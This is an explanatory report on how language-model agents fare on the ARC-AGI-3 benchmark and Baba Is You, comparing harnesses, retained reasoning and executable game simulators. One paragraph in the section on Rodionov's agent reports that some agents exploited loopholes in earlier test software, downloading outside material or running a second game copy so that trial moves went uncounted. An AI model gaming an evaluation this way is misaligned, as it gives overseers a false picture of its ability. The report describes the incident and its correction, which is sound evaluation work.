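The weighted scores add up to 3.03, and dividing by 15 gives 20.2%. An agent that won all five levels with twice the human number of actions would score 25%. A middling score can therefore mean that an agent lost many levels or that it won them slowly.

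The agent stopped at 150 actions because the official test ends a run at five times the baseline. A level that takes five times as many actions as the baseline earns only 4%, so the foundation expects this limit to make a negligible difference. The limit does have little effect on that level's score, but an agent that is slow to understand level 1 also loses its chance at the later levels, which carry 14/15 of the weight.

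### Why the first models scored below 1%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model could score about 0.5% by winning the first level of four of the 55 games at human speed and no other levels.

The official harness was deliberately simple and gave the model no tools. It told the model that it was playing a game and its goal was to win, and it carried the model's visible replies forward from turn to turn.

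Reading the grid does not seem to have been the main obstacle. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University that let it search its own history with code. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation takes this as evidence that a harness built around a few known games doesn't carry over to new ones.

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), ARC Prize studied 160 replays of public games by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. The researchers wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the model's written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

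The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned a container by its fourth move and the key that poured or dipped paint by its sixth, but it never used the two together to copy the target picture in the corner of the screen.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and used its moves to test rules that didn't apply.

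Winning a level didn't always help with the next one. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake did no harm until level 2, which required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is less direct because its official run returned no reasoning, and ARC Prize had to run it again in a mode that asked for fuller explanations.

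In most of these failures, the agent had not learned the rules. For example, a search algorithm would not have helped an agent that didn't know what the paint was for.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI blamed the official harness for much of its models' poor performance. GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest model in July, officially scored 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI points out that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its earlier moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

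The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 squares, so the record could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per square. People need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so a model could lose the start of a level before it reached the end.

OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the model's private reasoning and used *compaction*, which replaces old parts of the record with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

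OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison is reasonable because it uses the same model and games, and neither setting contains advice about puzzles. The comparison doesn't show how much each setting contributed.

ARC Prize responded that it tests every model in the same standard setup, without any company's special settings, to keep the comparison fair, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older programming interface that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

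ARC Prize's replays and OpenAI's explanation are compatible. A model that can't see its earlier reasoning would be expected to reopen questions it had already considered, as GPT-5.5 did. In the 8-puzzle tests by Schepanowski and Ling, GPT-5-Thinking kept returning to earlier positions when each request showed only its latest move. Forgetting doesn't explain Opus 4.7's errors well, though, because it carried the same wrong theory from one level to the next. OpenAI doesn't give a score for GPT-5.5 with the new settings, so the score might have risen from 0.43% by a lot or hardly at all.

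### GPT-6 Astra

Better models were also raising scores in the standard setup. Later in July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the official test. The Decoder reports that it solved five games no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level, and that ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to stronger reasoning.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with its standard harness and with a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), gives the scores for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

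| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal with the standard harness, probably because the model had to rebuild its understanding of the game on every turn there.

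Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI agents to need many more actions than people even when they won.

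The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered each of the 55 games once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The adapter cost less than the standard harness at every level of effort, even though its scores were higher.

Neither harness includes a simulator, a search algorithm or a tool for running code. Astra therefore counts as an LLM-only agent here, although the foundation acknowledges it can't see whether a company's servers use tools of their own. Astra kept symbolic notes on each game, but it wrote them itself.

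This is strong evidence that a language model can learn an unfamiliar puzzle game and win it without an outside planner, but weaker evidence about planning in the hardest puzzles. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and a narrow scope, and it chose them because untrained people can finish them.

### The scores in December

ARC Prize's *Results* table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. It gives only one score per entry and doesn't name the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a press report on results that ARC Prize released on December 4, gives separate scores for the two harnesses. Its adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those in the table.

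| Official score reported, 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

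The table omits Fable 5.2's score of 97.7% because the harness used is uncertain, but that score must come from a different setup than the 81.2%. The ranking also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall.

Many other models still do badly. In ARC Prize's table, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%, which is no better than the leading models did in the spring. These scores may come from the standard harness, so the models could do better in a different one.

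Agents that write programs about the games have also raised scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the competition's leaderboard with an open model running on a single graphics card. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 99% on the public games with Claude models.

### Baba Is You in July 2026

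In *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), Migdał and Grabowski tested models on Baba Is You, a game also used in the comparison between o1 and TheoryCoder, though with different levels. They extracted the levels and rules of the commercial version so that models could play it through text commands. An agent could make one or more moves, see what changed, undo moves or restart the level.

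Unlike o1, which had to plan every move in advance, an agent with an undo command can try a push, see the actual result and take it back. It therefore doesn't need to predict every board correctly.

Fifteen models played the eight introductory levels, with three attempts at each and an hour per attempt. These are some of the results.

| Model | Attempts won | Levels won at least once | Total cost |
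|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 8 of 8 | $12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 8 of 8 | $14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 8 of 8 | $41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96% | 8 of 8 | $6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88% | 8 of 8 | $98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63% | 7 of 8 | $59 |
| MiniMax M3 | 46% | 5 of 8 | $34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29% | 3 of 8 | $11 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 25% | 3 of 8 | $17 |

Migdał and Grabowski cite another test, from a year earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 4 could finish only the first of these levels, which takes a few moves in one direction. The weaker models of 2026 still failed levels meant to teach beginners, though some of their losses came from running out of time.

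GPT-5.5's perfect result is surprising, since it scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness for the introductory levels also deleted the model's reasoning between turns, so that flaw alone can't explain the low score. But GPT-5.5 averaged only eight turns per attempt in Baba Is You, and it probably knew the rules already. Losing its reasoning should do more harm in a game it has to learn over many turns.

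Migdał and Grabowski limited the 14-level second stage to models that had won every introductory level at least once. They effectively removed the time limit and used harnesses that preserve reasoning, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 13 levels, failing only a bonus level called Sunken Temple. GLM-5.2, an open model, solved 10. Gemini 3.5 Flash made hundreds of attempts without solving the harder levels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly submitted wrong solutions without checking them.

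Fable 5 failed only once. Although it could have tried moves, it attempted to reason out the whole solution first and reached its reasoning limit before it could finish. GPT-5.5 Pro, which thinks for longer than the ordinary GPT-5.5, also struggled on some hard levels that other leading models could solve.

One human player was still much faster than the models. Migdał and Grabowski timed a recording of Vinny, a streamer who played the game live on the day it came out. He was about 4 times as fast as Fable 5 and 13 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, and he also solved the bonus level. He is only one player, though, and he could learn from each level as he played them in order, while the models started every level from scratch. The result doesn't conflict with Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, where the score counts actions and ignores thinking time.

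The experiments cost more than $2,000, so Migdał and Grabowski ran each model only once on the second stage. One run is enough to show that a model can solve a level, but a small difference between two models could be luck. A low price per token didn't always save money. GLM-5.2 cost about a quarter as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that its total bill was 1.7 times as high.

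Prior knowledge is harder to rule out. The prompts didn't name the game, but the models recognised it from the board. Migdał and Grabowski had Fable 5 search all 522 winning runs for memorised solutions, and it found only one that had recalled a walkthrough, for the wrong level. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost a level after confidently mistaking it for another and applying that level's solution. The models did benefit from knowing the general rules, such as that a player wins immediately if the same object is both "you" and "win". The test therefore measures planning in a familiar game better than it measures learning a new one.

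It also isn't a clean test of LLM-only agents, because Claude Code and Codex let a model write and run programs, including search programs, and the scores don't show which runs used a search.

### How much of the failure lay in the harness?

With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. A 55-point gain in the same harness suggests that the harness was not the only problem. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37 points. But similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3% on the easier public games, so the model seems to matter too, despite Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

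Whether GPT-5.6 Sol still fails at these games depends on what its score is compared with. Its public score was about 35 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, and the new settings raised it by 25 points, closing 72% of that gap. The same gain closed only 29% of the gap to a perfect score. The harness therefore explains most of GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall against an ordinary player, but most of the difference between it and Astra came from the model.

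The models from the spring are harder to judge because none has a score with the adapter. The standard harness certainly held them back, but it didn't make the games unwinnable, since Fable 5.2 later scored 81.2% with it. Opus 4.7's mistakes about the rules also seem to come from the model rather than the harness.

Deleted reasoning can't explain o1's losses in Sokoban and Push Boulders in the same way, because o1 wrote each plan in a single answer and no harness could interrupt its thinking. Unlike the Baba Is You agents of 2026, o1 couldn't see the board after each move or take back a mistake. Those agents also ran on much stronger models, and no result here shows how much each advantage helped.

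## Does an explicit model of the game still help a strong language model?

An explicit model still helps, but much less than it did when TheoryCoder was compared with o1. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, agents that write a program of the game and check it against past moves score a few points higher than agents that keep notes in ordinary text, and they usually cost two to three times as much to run. The strongest models of late 2026 win nearly every public game either way, so an explicit model now mostly helps them win in fewer moves. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are RHAE on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels.

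### An agent that tests its own simulator

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes an agent built on Codex, an OpenAI program that lets a language model edit files and run code. Unlike TheoryCoder, the agent starts without hand-written operators or a description of the game, so it has to work out the objects, the rules and the goal from the boards it sees. It plays in a loop:

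1. Codex makes some moves, and the software records every board.
2. Codex writes a Python model of the game, with a transition function, code that converts a board into a state and back again, and a planner.
3. A verifier replays the recorded moves in the model and compares the predicted boards with the real ones.
4. A script asks Codex to simplify the code by replacing special cases with general rules.
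5. The planner looks for a winning sequence in the model. A plan executor then makes the moves one at a time in the real game and stops as soon as a board differs from the prediction.

Simplification matters because many programs can fit a short record, and the more general ones are more likely to work on the next level. Step 4 targets special cases like GPT-4o's repair for "rock is flag", which covered only rocks and flags. The executor limits the damage from a faulty model because the agent usually loses only one move before discovering the error. But Codex can also send moves directly to the game, so the verifier and executor help only if Codex follows the prompt and uses them.

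The agent finished 15 games and scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and 41.29% with GPT-5.4. Service failures or usage limits cut short seven of the ten games that GPT-5.5 didn't finish, so its score would probably have been somewhat higher without them.

The results were uneven. GPT-5.4 got a perfect score on one game where GPT-5.5 got 57.8%, and on another it won seven of nine levels while GPT-5.5 won four. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong model too early and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives.

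Earlier versions of the test software had also let agents cheat. One agent appears to have downloaded outside material about its game, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without having them counted. Rodionov closed these loopholes and discarded the results. Simpler agents had been more likely to use the loopholes, which would have biased any comparison between simple and elaborate agents.

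### Text notes against verified code

The May agent combined an executable model, simplification and verification, so its score doesn't show which of them helped. Rodionov separated them two months later in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, using four versions of a simpler agent:

- *Text notes* requires Codex to keep a written description of how the game works.
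- *Unverified program* also requires a program of the game and a planner, in whatever form Codex likes.
- *Simplified program* adds regular prompts to simplify the code.
- *Verified program* adds a fixed structure for the code, ready-made helper programs, and the requirement to reproduce past boards exactly.

All four versions can write and run Python. The text-notes agent can write a quick search for a route and throw it away afterwards, so its score doesn't show what a language model can do without code.

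| Model and reasoning effort | Text notes | Unverified program | Simplified program | Verified program | Cost of verified program, relative to text notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% | 3.3 times |
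| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% | 3.4 times |

The GPT-5.6 Sol results come from a follow-up with updated software, so the fair comparisons for that model are between the two versions in the same row. Costs are token counts weighted by list price, so an output token counts six times as much as a new input token.

The verified program came first in every row. The unverified program did worse than text notes in three of four settings, including both GPT-5.5 settings. Rodionov attributes this to maintaining a simulator, which took effort away from playing the game.

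Simplification raised the score over the unverified program by 3.4 to 8.4 points in three settings, but lowered it by 2.9 points for GPT-5.4 at high effort, the weakest setting. One likely reason is that repeatedly reorganising a program is harmful when the program is still incorrect.

Verification replays every recorded attempt, starting with the first level, and requires all 4,096 squares of every settled board to match. A mismatch can reveal a visual clue that the agent had overlooked, but this strictness can also make the agent spend time on decorative details. The study can't isolate the effect of verification, because the verified version also had a fixed code structure and helper programs that the others lacked. No version combined text notes with simplification, and none used verification without simplification.

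A better model or more reasoning usually affected the score more than the choice of version. Averaged over the four versions, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added about 24 points, and moving from high to extra-high effort added about 14. For the text-notes agent with GPT-5.5 at high effort, switching to extra-high effort would have raised the score by 13.7 points and the cost by 8%, while switching to the verified program would have raised the score by 6.8 points and more than tripled the cost.

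Each agent played each game only once, so the smaller differences may be luck. In one game, the verified program with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 4.8%, while text notes scored 90.6%. If the verified program had matched text notes on that game, its average would have been 3.4 points higher, which is more than several of the gaps in the table. The overall ranking is more reliable than any single margin. The verified version came first in all four main settings, which would happen only about once in 256 tries if the four versions were equally good.

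With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both text notes and the verified program completed all 183 levels. Text notes took 10,111 actions and the verified program took 7,758, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. At extra-high effort, the verified program still completed every level, but text notes left five unfinished. Verification therefore made up for some reduction in effort, but text notes at maximum effort completed the same levels for about a third of what verification cost at extra-high effort.

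Verification doesn't become steadily less useful as models improve. Its advantage over text notes was 5.0, 13.1, 6.8, 2.3, 6.6 and 2.8 points, from the top row of the table to the bottom. As a share of the gap between the text-notes score and a perfect score, this advantage was largest for the strongest model. It was 8% of the gap for GPT-5.4 at high effort and 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort.

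### An accurate simulator is not enough

Rodionov's agents had to maintain a model of the game whether or not they needed one. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) instead varied who builds the simulator and when. Their agent, also called Tycho, keeps a structured record of the game and can write Python. In some versions, it can also call a second agent, the builder, to write or repair the simulator. They first tested Tycho with Claude Opus 4.8.

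| Who builds the simulator | Score | Next board predicted correctly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1% | – | $6,110 |
| The playing agent, when it chooses | 85.4% | 13.9% | $7,660 |
| The builder, when the playing agent asks | 88.5% | 16.2% | about $6,510 |
| The builder, automatically after errors | 83.1% | 88.1% | about $9,020 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate simulators but scored lower than the other two versions with a simulator. Lehmann and colleagues ran each version only once, so the order of these three could easily change. The clearest difference is the 9.4 points between building a simulator on request and not building one at all. When they resampled the games to check whether a few games explained that gap, the gap stayed between 4.0 and 15.8 points in 95% of the samples.

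In one game, an accurate simulator did not help the agent win. The agent had to move blocks with a gripper, and the builder reported several times that its program reproduced every observed move. But the agent had never won a level, so the program had no reliable test for winning. The builder guessed a goal from a picture at the edge of the board and found a long plan that reached it. When nothing happened, it tried another guess. After 13 calls to the builder and 314 actions, the agent had not completed a level.

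Most of the improvement over a bare model came from parts of the software other than the game simulator. Opus 4.8 scored 4.8% on these games in ARC Prize's standard harness, while Tycho scored 79.1% without a simulator and 88.5% in its best version with one. Tycho therefore gained about 74 of the 84 points without a simulator, though this is not a controlled comparison because the harnesses differ in many ways.

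### How much comes from memory and procedure?

Much of that improvement may come from a good record of earlier moves. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding one log file to an ordinary coding agent. The software writes every board, action and result to the file, and the agent searches it with text tools or Python. The instructions are about 30 lines long, compared with about 600 for Rodionov's May agent, and don't require a model of the game.

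Fox and colleagues limited every game to 500 actions and rescored Rodionov's published runs under the same limit. With GPT-5.5, the coding agent scored 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. Rodionov's agent scored 45.1% but used 5.8 times as many tokens, weighted by price. Adding the log therefore raised the coding agent's score by 17 of the 21 points it needed to match Rodionov's agent. The remaining four-point difference is uncertain because the margin of error on the 41.2% is 3.5 points and Rodionov's agent played each game only once.

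This is evidence against requiring a model of the game, but it doesn't show that such models are useless, because the agents with the log sometimes wrote one without being asked. In a maze game where the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 wrote a transition function, extended it as new kinds of switch appeared, and used breadth-first search to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, versus an average of 34.2% without the log. In another game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed the log through its own simulator to check the simulator's predictions, as Rodionov's verifier does.

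Much of the log's value came from the ability to run code. GPT-5.5 scored 27.2% when it could only read and search the log, and 38.3% when it could also use Python.

Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues, is built around a simulator, a Python function that predicts the next board. The agent maintains this function, tests it on the full record, and uses it to search for a plan. If a prediction fails during play, Schema cancels the queued moves. Its headline score is 98.98% with two Claude models. In a forum post, westurner quotes the developers' figure of 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

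Both figures include reruns. For the Claude score, Schema first played every game with Opus 4.8, then used the stronger Fable 5 to replay those that scored below 80%, keeping the better result for each game. The GPT-5.6 Sol score follows the same rule, with extra-high effort first and maximum effort for the reruns. Keeping the better result can only raise the score, sometimes by a lot. With GPT-5.5, Fox and colleagues' agent averaged 41.2% in single runs, but taking the best of five runs for each game gave 60.1%.

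Fox and colleagues also compared their agent with Schema on more equal terms. Both agents used Claude models, had a limit of 500 actions, and were scored on the better of two runs. Schema scored 84.4%, while their agent scored 82.1% and used 4.2 times fewer tokens. Tycho reached 100% without reruns, both with GPT-5.6 Sol and with Opus 5. That makes its result more impressive than Schema's, although Schema used weaker models for most games.

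Other developers have left the simulator out. NVIDIA had its general-purpose agent, AVO, interact with the games directly and gave it no special layer for building programs about them. NVIDIA did this to evaluate a general agent, so the choice doesn't show that a simulator would have made AVO worse.

Some of the apparent benefit of an explicit game model may also come from simple procedures. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) removed all the instructions specific to ARC-AGI-3, including the one to keep a description of the game. The resulting agent still had Python and a full record but scored lower than the text-notes agent, even with GPT-5.6 Sol.

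Rodionov then made two small changes that added no knowledge about any game. Telling the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty raised its score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and effort. Having a script, rather than Codex, restart lost levels closed 34% to 60% of the remaining gap. The improvements came with higher costs, so some of them may reflect more reasoning.

### What the newest models gain

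In November 2026, Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with four newer models and ran each version three times. Average scores all fell between 98.7% and 100%, too close to separate the versions any longer. The agents completed 1,196 of 1,200 games. Only the number of actions and the cost still differed clearly between versions.

| Model | Actions, no simulator | Actions, automatic repair | Cost, no simulator | Cost, automatic repair |
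|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 | 6,516 | $26 | $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 | 6,277 | $49 | $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 | 7,050 | $142 | $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 | 6,791 | $164 | $449 |

All four models needed fewer actions with a simulator that the builder repaired automatically. In a game-by-game comparison, the reduction was about 4.5% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 6% for Astra and Opus 5.5, and 12% to 14% for Fable 5.2. Based on the totals in the table, avoiding one action cost between 25 and 55 cents.

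When GPT-6.2 Sol could choose whether to write a simulator, it averaged 6,623 actions at a cost of $35. This achieved 80% of the reduction in actions from automatic repair, for an extra $9 instead of $138.

Given the same option to build a simulator, the Claude models called the builder only once in twelve runs and never used the provided tools to edit the game model. They did write their own search programs, so their "no simulator" results don't show how well they would play without code. But they used fewer actions only when the software forced them to maintain a tested game model, which suggests that a strong language model doesn't always recognise when a game model would be useful.

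These games leave little room to reduce the number of actions further. The shortest known solutions to all 25 take 5,499 actions in total, and Astra with automatic repair was already within 14% of that. Saving a few hundred actions is hard to justify at these prices when an action costs nothing and ARC-AGI-3 lets players restart a level. The same saving could be worth much more in a game where one wrong push loses the level permanently.

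Reaching 100% has also become much cheaper. Opus 5 cost about $2,990 when it first did so with Tycho. Less than four months later, GPT-6.2 Sol did so for about $35.

### Did GPT-6 Astra build its own world model?

In the official tests, GPT-6 Astra had no simulator and no tool for running code, but it wrote down a model of each game. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded the objects, their coordinates, the rules and any unfinished plans in its notes, using a shorthand it made up as it played.

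In a game about moving parts that change length, one of Astra's notes reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 refer to colours, so the note is a plan for changing two of the parts in order. Another note records the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 had done this before Astra, translating the games into algebraic notation and working out equations for reflections.

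These notes are an explicit world model, but they aren't executable, so Astra had to apply the rules in its own reasoning, as o1 did when its prompt contained the rules of Baba Is You. Astra had the kind of knowledge that TheoryCoder stored in Python, but it played as an LLM-only agent.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in Fox and colleagues' harness, where it could execute code. Astra built its own hybrid planner, writing board readers, simulators, search algorithms and planners for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then wrote others to handle combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a script to compare its predictions with the real board.

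Lehmann and colleagues counted how many of GPT-6.2 Astra's actions matched a plan from Tycho's built-in planner, as a rough measure of how much the model relied on search. The share was 4% when building a simulator was optional, 46% when the agent could request one from the builder, and 79% with automatic repair. These figures leave out searches that the agent programmed itself, and a match doesn't prove that the plan caused the action. Still, they show how much the software around a model can change the way it plays, even when the score stays at 100%.

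### Hidden games and small models

None of these comparisons between agents with and without a simulator used hidden games, which are harder. In the standard harness, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the semi-private set, compared with 4.8% on the public games. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the games were public, so their training data may have included solutions. Rodionov hid the game and benchmark names from the agents, but a model could still have recognised a board.

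It is hard to predict whether verification would matter more or less on hidden games. Testing a theory against the record should be more useful when the rules are unfamiliar. But an agent may have seen too little of the game for the test to expose a mistake, and it may never find the goal.

The competition for open-source agents does use hidden games, and its conditions are much harsher. An agent has no internet access, so it can't call a company's model. It has to run an open model on a single graphics card and finish all the games within nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes early attempts that scored between 0% and 0.27%. Those agents kept restarting levels and never found the goal.

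The Duck Harness from Tufa Labs won the competition's first midway award for a leading open-source entry, worth $37,500, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*. Its design is deliberately simple, with a local model that writes and runs short pieces of Python. Sarbloh, the agent introduced in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, adds ready-made software for recognising structure on the board. It scored 16.53%, 13.7 times the Duck Harness's score with the same open model and hardware.

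According to the paper's full title, perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3. The result is evidence that perception is important for a small model, but it doesn't show that planning is unimportant, because it compares two complete systems that may differ in other ways.

Frieder reports a score of 75.56% in *No Silver Bullets* using similar hardware, so hardware limits alone don't explain the earlier entries' low scores. But we can't tell from a single total how much of Frieder's result came from the programs about the games and how much came from the model that wrote them.

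In Rodionov's tests of GPT-5.4 at high effort, an unverified program didn't help, simplifying the program lowered the score, and full verification added only five points. These results suggest that a small model may not gain much from being told to write a simulator. A weaker player would benefit more from a correct simulator but is less likely to write one.
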